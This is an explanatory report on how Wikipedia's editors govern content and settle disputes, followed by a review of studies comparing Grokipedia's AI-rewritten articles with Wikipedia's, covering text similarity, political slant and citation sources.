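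Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check claims against reliable published sources. Editors must put a citation right beside quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Any editor may remove such material if it lacks a citation. A separate ban on original research forbids editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. For example, if an oil company gave money to a senator who later voted for a pipeline, an editor cannot write that the donation bought the vote unless a published source makes that connection.

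Under Wikipedia's rules, people with a personal or financial stake in a subject should disclose it and propose changes on the article's discussion page instead of editing the article themselves. Paid editors must also disclose who is paying them. If Musk wanted a change to Wikipedia's article on xAI, he would be expected to ask for it in public.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy is officially non-negotiable, so editors cannot vote to set it aside. But they decide what it means for each article by arguing until they reach a rough consensus.

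### How editors rate sources

Because the weight an article gives each view depends on reliable sources, deciding which sources are reliable can affect the article's politics as much as anything in the neutrality policy. Editors argue about this on the public reliable sources noticeboard. Once they have discussed a source seriously at least twice, or held a request for comment (RfC) about it, they can record the outcome on the perennial sources list.

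Wikipedia's list of source ratings sorts sources into those that are generally reliable, those that editors disagree on or that need extra care, and those that are generally unreliable. Editors can also deprecate a source, as they did with the British tabloid the *Daily Mail* in 2017, so that the software warns anyone who tries to cite it. They can block links to a source if it is persistently spammed. A source's rating can differ by subject. After several requests for comment, editors rated Fox News generally reliable on most subjects but generally unreliable on politics and science.

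Editors appear to enforce these judgments. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023) found in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* that sources the community considered unreliable had stayed below 1% of references on the English edition. That is a success if the ratings are sound, but if editors rate right-leaning outlets more harshly than left-leaning ones with similar records of error, they have consistently applied a biased standard. Bias alone is not supposed to disqualify a source, so a fair test would compare outlets' ratings with their records of accuracy.

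Editors also reconsider sources after a change of leadership. The Wikipedia Flood (2026), an anonymous blog very hostile to Wikipedia, reported a request for comment on whether CBS News was still reliable under its new editor-in-chief, Bari Weiss. The discussion was inconclusive in early August 2026. One long-serving administrator had argued earlier that editors should wait to see how the change affected CBS's reporting. That standard is sensible because a new boss's known opinions are a reason to look more closely, but they don't show that the reporting has changed.

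### How a dispute proceeds

Suppose an editor adds a claim to a senator's article that she exaggerated her military record, and cites a tabloid. A second editor considers the source too weak and reverts the edit, restoring the earlier version. If neither gives way, the dispute can go through the stages below, though many disputes skip some.

| Stage | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
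| Reverted edit | Any editor | Both versions, with account names and times |
| Talk page | The editors who take part | The whole discussion |
| Third opinion | One uninvolved editor, who only gives advice | The advice, on the talk page |
| Noticeboard | Editors who follow that kind of problem | The discussion and its archive |
| Request for comment | Everyone who takes part, with an uninvolved editor judging the outcome | All comments and usually a closing statement |
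| Arbitration Committee | Up to 15 elected editors | Most evidence, and each member's votes |
| Sanctions and page protection | Administrators or the committee | A log of who acted, when and why |

The first editor should explain her case on the talk page, the discussion page attached to every article. If she and her opponent keep reverting each other, an administrator may block them both. The usual limit is three reverts on a page within 24 hours. When only two people disagree, either can ask for a third opinion. Editors can also use a noticeboard to bring in others who know a particular rule, so the dispute about the tabloid might go to the reliable sources noticeboard.

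An RfC invites the whole community to comment and usually runs for 30 days. An uninvolved editor then closes it by summarizing the consensus. The closer should weigh the arguments against policy instead of counting votes, so three people who show that no reliable source supports the sentence should outweigh ten who merely dislike the senator. This gives the closer a lot of discretion, but anyone can read the same comments and challenge the result.

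Many RfCs are never resolved. In *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia*, Im and colleagues (2018) collected 7,316 RfCs from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten people who often closed them. Editors formally closed about 57% of the RfCs, while about a third of the total went stale, with neither a formal closure nor an informal settlement. Some of the stale RfCs had begun with a badly explained question, and others had turned into bickering or attracted too few outsiders. When an RfC goes stale, the article usually stays as it was, which favors whoever wrote the existing text.

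Editors can also win disputes through persistence. *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (Yasseri et al., 2012) found that a small number of users carried out most edit wars, in which editors repeatedly undo one another's changes. These wars often ended because somebody intervened, one side was exhausted or one side had more people, rather than because anyone had the better argument.

The last step is the Arbitration Committee. According to Wikipedia's *Dispute resolution requests/ArbCom* page, its main duty is to make final, binding decisions in serious conduct disputes that the community has failed to resolve. It can ban the editor who keeps adding the sentence about the senator, but it does not normally decide whether the sentence is fair. Administrators, who are experienced editors with extra powers, can also impose penalties, and they can protect a page so that only established accounts,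 or only administrators, can change it.

The record of all this is unusually complete. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, published an administrator's reply to critics who wanted every change to be traceable. He agreed with them and noted that Wikipedia had met this demand 23 years earlier. He gave the example of an account he had blocked, where anyone could check the warnings, the block, the reason for it and that he had imposed it. But most editors use pseudonyms, and the site's records do not show what they arrange elsewhere.

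### The 2025 case on Palestine-Israel articles

The Arbitration Committee had dealt with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in four cases since 2008. Editing disputes grew worse after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed. Editors argued on talk pages over words such as "genocide" and "apartheid". In June 2024 they rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, as unreliable on Israel and Zionism. Several publications then accused groups of pro-Palestinian editors of coordinating their work, and complaints about individual editors reached the committee.

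Hundreds of users took part in months of public discussion. According to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, the committee barred eight people from the subject, six pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel. Their offenses included repeatedly undoing other people's edits, closing debates on their own authority, insulting opponents and misrepresenting sources. The committee did not rule on which side's account of the conflict was right. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) reports that the case closed on 23 January.

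Six bans on one side and two on the other do not show that the articles leaned toward the side with six. That side may have had more editors or drawn more complaints to the committee, or its editors may have broken more rules without much effect on the text.

The committee created a new restriction for people who edit little besides this conflict. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) explains that, in any 30 days, no more than a third of a restricted editor's edits to articles and talk pages may be to protected pages on the subject. Administrators can impose this limit on people who have broken no other rule. The committee also voted 8 to 6 against banning one of the pro-Israel editors from the whole site, and gave that editor a suspended ban instead. Each arbitrator's vote is public.

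Wikipedia logs every edit, but in two cases the evidence that editors had coordinated came from outside its own records. In April 2025 its Arbitration Committee banned two editors for misconduct off the site. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that the committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier on a chat channel belonging to the campaign group Tech for Palestine. In 2008 Wikipedia sanctioned five editors over a campaign by the pro-Israel group CAMERA, after the website The Electronic Intifada published the group's emails.

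The sentences that banned editors wrote stay in place until someone changes them. In October 2026 the ADL's *Damage Done* complained that the work of banned editors was still unreviewed. The following month, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* described twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia and accused the ADL of running a pressure campaign. Both organizations are parties to the dispute, so neither is a neutral judge of the articles. But the ADL's complaint about unreviewed work is easy to check, because the edit histories show which sentences the banned editors wrote and which survive.

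### What studies of the articles have found

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu used Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase index to score 28,382 articles on American politics as they stood in January 2011. Wikipedia's early political articles leaned Democratic on average, and the average moved toward neutral over the site's first decade. This was mainly because newer articles leaned the other way, as revision had done little to change the slant of the older ones.

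In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu gave each article a slant score *s*, negative for Democratic and positive for Republican, and defined its bias as |*s*|, its distance from zero. If one article scores −0.3 and another 0.3, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.3. An encyclopedia could therefore have an average slant of zero even if every article in it were slanted, which matters because people read individual articles.

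They compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats and were more biased. About 73% of them contained at least one of the partisan phrases, against 34% of Britannica's. Much of the difference arose because Wikipedia's articles were longer and had more room for such phrases. Per word, the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias. The gap between paired articles was smaller when Wikipedia's version had more revisions.

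Wikipedia's articles on immigration tended to lean Republican, perhaps only because the subject calls for phrases that the index counts as Republican, such as "illegal immigration" and "border security". Wikipedia has also changed since 2011, so these scores are weak evidence about the articles that Grok rewrote in 2025.

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi et al., 2019) analyzed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. It estimated each editor's politics from how much they edited liberal and conservative subjects, a method that a survey of editors broadly supported. Articles with a balanced mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors were of higher quality than articles whose editors were all on one side or mostly moderate. The effect was strongest in politics. Mixed groups also had longer talk pages and appealed to Wikipedia's policies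 more often.

The study measured quality with an automated grade that imitates the community's ratings using features such as length, structure and references. A well-organized article with many citations can still be slanted, so the study supports the idea that opponents can work well together but does not show that their articles are neutral. Editors also choose what to work on, and partisans who can tolerate the other side may be more likely to stay. If so, adding random partisans to an article would not have the same effect.

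In *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, Kalla and Aronow (2015) added true facts to Wikipedia's articles on US senators, choosing at random whether each fact was positive or negative. Editors were 36% more likely to remove the negative facts within 12 hours, which favored senators of both parties. Wikipedia's strict rules about living people probably don't explain this, because the same rules covered recently retired senators and there was no such difference for them. Supporters or staff guarding the articles of serving politicians are a more plausible explanation, though the experiment did not identify who removed what. If Grokipedia is harsher than Wikipedia on serving politicians of both parties, the reason may be that Wikipedia is too kind to them.

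The best-known recent evidence that Wikipedia leans left is David Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024). Rozado collected 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of public figures and organizations, sampled Wikipedia paragraphs that mention them, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to label the sentiment toward each term. Right-leaning American presidents, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and journalists tended to appear in somewhat more negative contexts than their left-leaning counterparts.

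Rozado had no separate measure of what the politicians had done, so some of the gap could reflect their conduct. The model could also have its own political leaning. But the results showed no gap between left- and right-leaning British members of parliament, or between left- and right-leaning American think tanks. A model biased against anything right-wing would probably have produced a gap there too. Rozado called the results suggestive, which seems right.

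*The Wisdom of the Crowd is not a Forgone Conclusion* (Krebs, Oeberst and von der Beck, 2023) compared articles on controversial subjects in several encyclopedias. Wikipedia's articles were not significantly more slanted than Britannica's. Conservapedia, which a conservative activist founded to counter Wikipedia, and RationalWiki, which is openly skeptical, both used more moral language. An encyclopedia's stated purpose therefore seems to affect its text, perhaps by attracting contributors who share it.

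Researchers have also begun to use Wikipedia's idea of neutrality to judge Grokipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), researchers had several language models rate articles from both encyclopedias against a definition of neutrality based on NPOV. This could have favored Wikipedia, so they repeated the ratings on 100 pairs of articles without the definition, and the direction of the ratings hardly changed. The check reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because language models learn from Wikipedia and may have absorbed its idea of neutrality in training.

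Wikipedia's coverage of American politics seems more likely to have a modest left lean than none, though the size of the lean depends heavily on the measure and the subject. If Grokipedia's political articles were slightly to the right of Wikipedia's, the difference could therefore be a correction for that lean, but a large difference would be harder to explain that way.

### Larry Sanger's case against Wikipedia

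Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia with Wales in 2001, left in 2002 and has often criticized it since. In 2025 he published nine proposals for reform, which he called the Nine Theses. He based them on an argument about how the editors' idea of neutrality had changed.

Sanger says the original policy required articles to present competing views without revealing which one the writer favored. Editors later became more willing to state a conclusion in Wikipedia's own voice when the sources they trusted agreed on it. Those sources are mostly universities and established news organizations, and any lean they share enters the encyclopedia as fact. The perennial sources list excludes many of the outlets that would challenge it. Dissenting editors lose arguments, and some leave or are blocked. The editors who remain then reach consensus more easily and can mistake it for neutrality.

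Academic research supports part of this history. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2023) found that English Wikipedia went from being fairly noncommittal about fringe claims to firmly rejecting them. The neutrality rules were ambiguous, editors fought over how to interpret them, and many on the losing side left. Steinsson thinks this made Wikipedia more reliable, but notes that it also gave the site "the perception of a liberal bent in U.S. politics". He and Sanger largely agree that the interpretation of the policy changed, but disagree about whether it was an improvement.

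Critics usually reply to Sanger that his version of neutrality would create a false balance. If an article gave equal standing to astronomers and to people who think the moon landings were a hoax, its readers would be worse informed. This argument is convincing for the moon landings but less so for drug legalization, one of Sanger's own examples, where experts disagree partly about values. On such questions, an editor who reports an expert consensus should separate what the experts have found from what they recommend.

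Several of his remedies have problems. He wants Wikipedia to allow competing articles on the same subject, but the findings of Shi and colleagues suggest that separating opposing editors would lose some of the benefits of making them argue. The same findings support his worry about dissenters leaving, since a group is no longer mixed without them. He also wants Wikipedia's most powerful editors to reveal their names. This would make hidden interests easier to detect, but could also expose volunteers to harassment or, in some countries, arrest.

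Sanger tried to change Wikipedia from within, but in June 2026 editors banned him indefinitely over his promotion of a project on intellectual diversity. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that they accused him of canvassing, or recruiting supporters from outside to influence a decision. He denies this and has called the site a "mob-rule anarchy". Techdirt argues in *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) that Wikipedia allowed the draft project, but that he broke the rules by trying to recruit his followers.

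A site that decides things by discussion needs some rule against canvassing, or whoever has the most followers could win every argument. But the rule is difficult for people who think the community is unrepresentative, because recruiting new members is the obvious way to change that. They can still invite people to become editors, as long as they do not direct them to a particular debate. That is slow, and Sanger could reasonably doubt that the newcomers would stay.

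### How administrators captured the Croatian edition

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own volunteers and elects its own administrators. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of far-right nationalists controlled the Croatian edition. They played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and distorted articles on Serbs and on gay and transgender people. In 2018 the news site Balkan Insight reported that the article on Jasenovac, the Ustaše's largest concentration camp, called it a "collection camp".

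The edition was small enough for a few determined people to dominate it. In 2013 it had 466 active editors, 27 of them administrators. Administrators can block editors and protect pages, which lets them remove opponents as easily as stop vandals. The people whose work needed correcting also controlled the talk pages and votes that should have corrected it.

Croatia's education minister advised students in 2013 not to use the Croatian edition, and historians recommended the English one instead. It took until 2021 for the Wikimedia Foundation to publish an investigation confirming the problem and for Wikipedia to ban the group. In March 2026 the Foundation also banned several administrators and users of the Serbian edition who supported Serbia's ruling party.

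The Croatian case shows that people can steer an encyclopedia without owning it, and that a public record does not guarantee a quick remedy. The record did help investigators establish who was responsible, because it listed the account behind each edit and block. The case also suggests that slant can be found by comparing editions that cover the same event but have different editors. A bias would escape notice only if several editions shared it.

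English Wikipedia has far more editors, but some of its subjects attract only a handful. Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a group of its editors of distorting the history of the Holocaust in Poland. The Arbitration Committee opened a case and barred two editors from the subject. Konieczny (2025) has since argued that Grabowski and Klein's main conclusions are misleading or false.

### Jimmy Wales and the article on Gaza

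Wikipedia's closest equivalent to an owner's intervention came in November 2025, when Wales objected to the article "Gaza genocide". Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) notes that the article described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing the claim to anyone. An editor had already locked the page on 28 October because of disputes over its text, according to The Verge's *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*. Some news outlets wrongly reported that Wales had locked it.

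Wales posted a statement on the talk page on 2 November. Gizmodo quotes him as calling the article "particularly egregious". He wanted editors to stop presenting the genocide as fact in Wikipedia's own voice, and to separate the reporting of conduct and casualties from the legal question. He suggested saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide" (Wilmot, 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*). He wrote that he was speaking for himself and not for the Foundation, on whose board he sits, and mentioned that he was leading a working group on neutrality.

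Many editors were angry. One told Wales to "show your homework and argue your position", and added that Wales was just an editor. An unpublished Signpost draft, which Wales warned could misrepresent his views, quotes more of the exchange. The first person to reply wrote that editors had spent dozens of hours on discussions and requests for comment to reach the existing text. Another asked why Wikipedia should give partisan governments' opinions the same weight as those of UN bodies and human rights scholars. Wales answered that neutrality required it, because major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue and Wikipedia's job was to document that debate.

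Both sides appealed to the same policy. Wales relied on the rule against stating seriously contested claims as facts. His opponents relied on due weight, which weighs views by their prominence in reliable sources, and they did not consider an accused government or its allies reliable on whether it had committed the crime. The disagreement was therefore about whose objections make a claim "seriously contested". Wales later said, in December, that taking a side would require "nearly unanimity within the community" (GZERO Media, 2025). The written policy has no such threshold, and applying it everywhere would let a small group of editors prevent Wikipedia from stating almost any conclusion as fact.

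The article still presented the claim as fact in mid-December, about six weeks after Wales objected. He had no power to overrule the editors. He gave up his last administrative powers on English Wikipedia in 2023, after an editor asked the Arbitration Committee to examine his conduct in another dispute (The Signpost, *Staff departures at Wikimedia Foundation, Jimbo hands in the bits*, 2023). He kept the title of founder but can no longer use it to give himself or anyone else advanced powers.

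A founder can influence people without formal powers. Some editors may defer to Wales, and his remarks brought the article a lot of press attention. But he made his request in public, and anyone can compare the text before and after it. If the article had changed to match his wording, a researcher could have seen who changed it and what reasons they gave.

### The rule against articles written by language models

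In March 2026 the editors of English Wikipedia prohibited the use of large language models to write or rewrite articles, except to polish one's own writing or translate articles from other language editions. Their main reason was that text from these models often breaks the core content policies, for example by citing sources that do not exist or do not support the claim. Since August 2025 editors had already been able to get suspected machine-written articles deleted quickly.

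The ban responded to a real influx of machine-written articles. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran detection software on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. It flagged about 5% as machine-written. They had set the software to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so most of these are unlikely to be false alarms. Some of the flagged articles promoted a business or a political view.

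Wikipedia enforces the rule partly with software. A filter added in December 2025 checks for signs of machine-written text, and another added in September 2026 checks for citations that a chatbot may have supplied. Since that month the site has also warned people who paste in text carrying hidden traces of a chatbot. A careful user can avoid all of these by retyping or editing the text, so the rule will keep out careless contributors more reliably than determined ones.

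The rule makes Wikipedia a somewhat better benchmark for an encyclopedia that a language model writes, because if the same models wrote both, they could share a slant that comparing them wouldn't reveal. A researcher could reduce this risk further by using the versions of Wikipedia's articles from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which the edit histories preserve. Those versions don't cover later events, including most of Musk's involvement in American politics.

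## Comparing Grokipedia's text and citations with Wikipedia's

The most direct way to look for slant in Grokipedia is to compare each article with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. There are hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many to read, so researchers use software to measure how much of Wikipedia's text Grok kept and which sources each version cites. The results show fairly clearly where Grok changed Wikipedia's articles, but they are weaker evidence about whether the changes favor one political side.

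### How to measure the similarity of two articles

Triedman and Mantzarlis made the largest comparison. They collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles between 28 and 30 October 2025 and looked for a Wikipedia article with exactly the same title as each. Their results therefore describe version 0.1 of Grokipedia. Exact matching avoids false pairs, but it drops any article that has a different name on Grokipedia, and renaming an article can be a way of framing its subject.

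They cut each article into chunks of 250 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Neighboring chunks overlap by 100 tokens, so a sentence that one chunk cuts off usually appears whole in the next. An embedding model, in this case Google's EmbeddingGemma, then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model has learned to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The similarity of two chunks *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

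cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, suppose each vector had only two numbers, and Wikipedia's chunk was (3, 4) and Grokipedia's was (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each vector has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared each Wikipedia chunk with every chunk of the matching Grokipedia article and used the closest match, so moving a paragraph would not make an article look different.

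This method misses small changes. If Wikipedia's text has police dispersing "protesters" and Grokipedia's has them dispersing "rioters", only one word in the chunk differs and its vector hardly changes. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn about this too, and about switches between active and passive voice. The method can also miss additions. If Grok copied a Wikipedia article and added ten paragraphs of criticism, every Wikipedia chunk would still have a perfect match.

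A low similarity, on the other hand, need not be political. One of the low-scoring pairs is on Soylent, a meal-replacement drink.

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) started from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia. They downloaded these in November 2025, the month Grokipedia's version 0.2 replaced version 0.1. For each pair of articles, they calculated eight similarity scores covering shared words, shared phrases, meaning and style. They then used principal components analysis to find the single scale that captures the most variation in the eight scores. That scale captured 94% of the variation, so the scores mostly measure the same thing.

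An earlier version of the study, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, gives the average of each of the eight scores. The average similarity in meaning was 0.86, but the average overlap in three-word sequences was 0.37. Two articles can therefore have a high cosine similarity even though Grok has reworded most of the text, so a cosine of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of an article is the same.

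### Which articles Grok rewrote

In Triedman and Mantzarlis's data, Grokipedia articles with the notice crediting Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, and articles without it averaged 0.77. Mohammadi and Yasseri found a similar split without using the notice. Their combined similarity scores formed two separate groups, with 34% of pairs very similar and 66% clearly different. In the different group, Grokipedia's articles averaged 8,983 words and Wikipedia's averaged 6,915. Grokipedia's articles in this group also scored at university-graduate level on a standard readability formula, about six school grades above Wikipedia's. In the similar group, length and difficulty were about the same.

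Grok changed articles on disputed subjects more than others. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 2,056 articles on Grokipedia from Wikipedia's list of controversial topics. Their average similarity to the Wikipedia versions was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Of these articles, 93% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of the whole site. Articles on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament also had average similarities below 0.8.

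Grok also concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles. In Triedman and Mantzarlis's random sample of 30,000, most of the short, unfinished articles kept Wikipedia's text, as did most articles on sports, biology and computing.

Controversial articles also tend to be long, popular and full of references, so it is hard to tell which of these things led Grok to rewrite them. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, tried to separate them using a snapshot of version 0.1 from 29 October to 2 November 2025. They fitted this equation:

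log[P / (1 − P)] = α₀ + α₁V + α₂E + α₃R + α₄D + α₅(E × D)

P is the probability that Grok rewrote a page. V is the number of page views on Wikipedia, E the number of recent edits, R the number of references, and D the number of recent reverts, which indicate disputes. V, E, R and D each take one of four levels, from low to very high. A positive α₃, for example, means that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references than pages with few, among pages with the same levels of views, edits and reverts.

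The number of references on a page was the best predictor of whether Grok rewrote it. Pages with more edits and reverts were also more likely to be rewritten. Among pages similar in these respects, those with more views more often kept Wikipedia's text. This seems to contradict the study's introduction, which says that Grok rewrote prominent topics more, but both could be true because popular pages usually have more references and more disputes.

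The same equation can predict whether a page appears on Grokipedia, and popularity mattered most in that prediction. With the other factors held constant, the chance of inclusion rose from 0.5% for a page with few views to 83% for one with very many.

An owner who wanted to influence as many readers as possible would probably have rewritten the most popular pages first, so the result for page views is mild evidence against that plan. The result for reverts fits a plan to change disputed articles, but it also fits an innocent instruction to improve articles that editors could not agree on. Hadad and colleagues counted every page without the notice as rewritten, including some that Grok had copied word for word, such as the one on the Mejia power station.

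### Whether rewriting changed how articles judge people

Rewriting an article does not necessarily change its politics. Hadad and colleagues examined this on popular pages that both encyclopedias have, 185 of them on current US politics, 150 on geopolitics and 60 on conspiracy theories. Software reduced each sentence to who did what to whom, and classed the relation as supportive, hostile or neutral. A sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Donald Trump with a peace deal becomes a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. For each person or organization, they then calculated a balance:

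S = (supportive − hostile) / (supportive + hostile)

A politician who receives six supportive links and two hostile ones has a balance of 0.5. Each person or organization has one balance for incoming links and another for outgoing links. More than three quarters of them had nearly the same balances in both encyclopedias. A few, such as Marco Rubio and the commentator Candace Owens, had clearly different balances.

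This suggests that Grok usually kept Wikipedia's account of who opposed whom. But the analysis left out anyone who appeared in only one of the encyclopedias, so it could not detect a critic whom Grok had added or removed. It also combined all the pages on a topic, which would hide a change to a single biography. And it would miss a phrase such as "the disgraced senator", which affects how readers judge a person but does not create a link.

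Hadad and colleagues also studied the introductions separately. A small language model labeled whether each sentence praised someone and whether it focused on a dispute. An introduction with ten sentences, three of them admiring, scores 0.3 for praise. The researchers chose this model after reviewing answers from several, and found that the others gave moderately to highly similar scores.

The praise scores of Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's introductions to the same subjects correlated at 0.47 for US politics and 0.65 for geopolitics, and the dispute scores at 0.41 and 0.65. The largest exceptions the study names include Trump, Rubio, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Grokipedia's introductions to these contained more praise and less about disputes than Wikipedia's. Its introductions to Rudy Giuliani, the activist Laura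 Loomer and the Infowars host Alex Jones also contained more praise.

Everyone on that list is on the right, so this is the clearest sign of political slant in the study. But it is hard to say how general the slant is. A correlation would not reveal a shift across all the articles, because if every introduction's praise score rose by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect. The US pages were labeled by party, so the average change for Democrats and for Republicans would have been more useful than correlations and examples. The paper's introduction describes Grokipedia's language as more conflict-oriented, which is the opposite of what the researchers found for these politicians. In the conclusion they claim only localized shifts on some topics, which the evidence supports better.

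### Whether Grokipedia cites more sources or fewer

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia articles had almost twice as many citations as the matching Wikipedia articles. But Yasseri and Mohammadi found that Grokipedia had fewer references per 1,000 words, about 21 compared with Wikipedia's 35.

Part of the explanation is that the first figure is a total and the second is a rate. A much longer article can have more citations even though they are further apart. Suppose Wikipedia has a 500-word article with 17 citations, which is 34 per 1,000 words. If Grok expands it to 2,000 words with 21 citations per 1,000, the new article has 42 citations in total.

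The choice of articles explains the rest. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; heavily revised October 2026) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, using text collected in September 2026, months after Grokipedia's mass rewrite in March. Wikipedia's articles averaged 337 citations and Grokipedia's 258. Wikipedia's most-revised articles are already very long, averaging about 10,200 words, and Grokipedia's versions were only about 16% longer, which was not enough to make up for having fewer citations per word. Grokipedia therefore cites more sources than Wikipedia on the many subjects that Wikipedia covers briefly, but fewer on the famous subjects that Wikipedia covers at length.

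Grokipedia's citation counts also follow article length much more closely than Wikipedia's. In the same 1,000 pairs, each additional 1,000 words on Grokipedia came with about 21 more citations, whatever the subject. Wikipedia's rate varied about three times as much between articles. Mehdizadeh and colleagues think Grokipedia's pattern is consistent with a mechanical quota, though they cannot show that xAI set one. Wikipedia's rules require citations for contested claims in particular, so its articles should need more of them where people disagree. If Grok adds a citation every fifty words or so, a long reference list doesn't show that anyone sourced the contested claims with extra care.

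They also compared 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 with the versions from September 2026. The median citation rate hardly changed, from 22.3 to 21.9 per 1,000 words, so at least this feature of the launch version remained after the March rewrite.

### What kinds of source each encyclopedia cites

A change in the sources cited matters more than a change in the number of citations. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations from the 1,000 pairs into eight types. The table gives each type's share of all citations.

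| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Companies | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Advocacy groups, charities and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy pieces | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Posts, forums and other user-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% |

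A second model agreed with the first on 82% of a test sample of 400 citations. Two human coders usually agreed where the models did, but only 30% of the time where the models differed. The small difference in opinion pieces could therefore be an error, but the difference in academic sources is much too large to be one. It also appeared in all four broad subject areas and in a separate set of 200 articles that Wikipedia editors consider especially important.

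Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to have found the opposite. Academic sites made up 19 of the 100 websites Grokipedia cited most, but only two of Wikipedia's top 100. However, they classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited works. Wikipedia often cites a scholarly book through a link to Google Books or the Internet Archive, or without any link, so a count of academic websites misses it. The two studies also covered different articles, since Triedman and Mantzarlis included hundreds of thousands on minor subjects.

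The shortage of academic sources probably has more to do with how Grok finds sources than with politics, since a model that searches the web will find web pages more easily than the contents of books. The article pairs whose mix of sources differed most included those on the American Revolutionary War, the Holocaust, Marilyn Monroe and the children's fantasy series *Warriors*, all subjects that Wikipedia's editors can cover largely from books. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out that xAI has not published enough about how Grokipedia works for anyone to be sure of the cause.

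The rise in citations to think tanks and advocacy groups is more likely to matter politically, since many of these groups exist to promote a position. They supplied 16% of Grokipedia's citations in articles on geography and 14% in articles on history and society. Mehdizadeh and colleagues do not record which side the groups are on, so the rise alone does not show a political slant. A researcher could check for one by placing the groups on a left-right scale, much as Groseclose and Milyo did for newspapers.

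### Unreliable sources, and whose list to use

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations in Grokipedia's launch version against Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Sources that Wikipedia editors rate "generally reliable" made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Sources rated "generally unreliable" made up 2.9% of Wikipedia's citations and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to blacklisted sites, which Wikipedia tries to keep out, was nearly four times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, but was only about 0.1%.

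Counting articles instead of citations can make these small shares look much larger. On Wikipedia, 0.6% of articles cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 5.5% on Grokipedia. Some of that ninefold difference comes from length, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a blacklisted site. The gap was wider among articles without the notice, at 0.9% on Wikipedia and 11.7% on Grokipedia. Among Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, the share was 21.7%.

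Wikipedia is bound to do well by this measure because its editors wrote the list and try to follow it. If those editors are biased against conservative outlets, an encyclopedia that treated those outlets fairly would look unreliable.

Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the test with reliability scores from 0 to 1, which other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites. Sites that scored 0.6 or more made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share was therefore 22% lower, compared with 39% lower for the "generally reliable" sources on Wikipedia's own list. The two lists cover different sites, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Wikipedia's list exaggerates the difference and isn't the only reason for it. The two lists gave more similar results for the least reliable sites. Sites that scored below 0.2 had three times as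 large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, though the share was again tiny.
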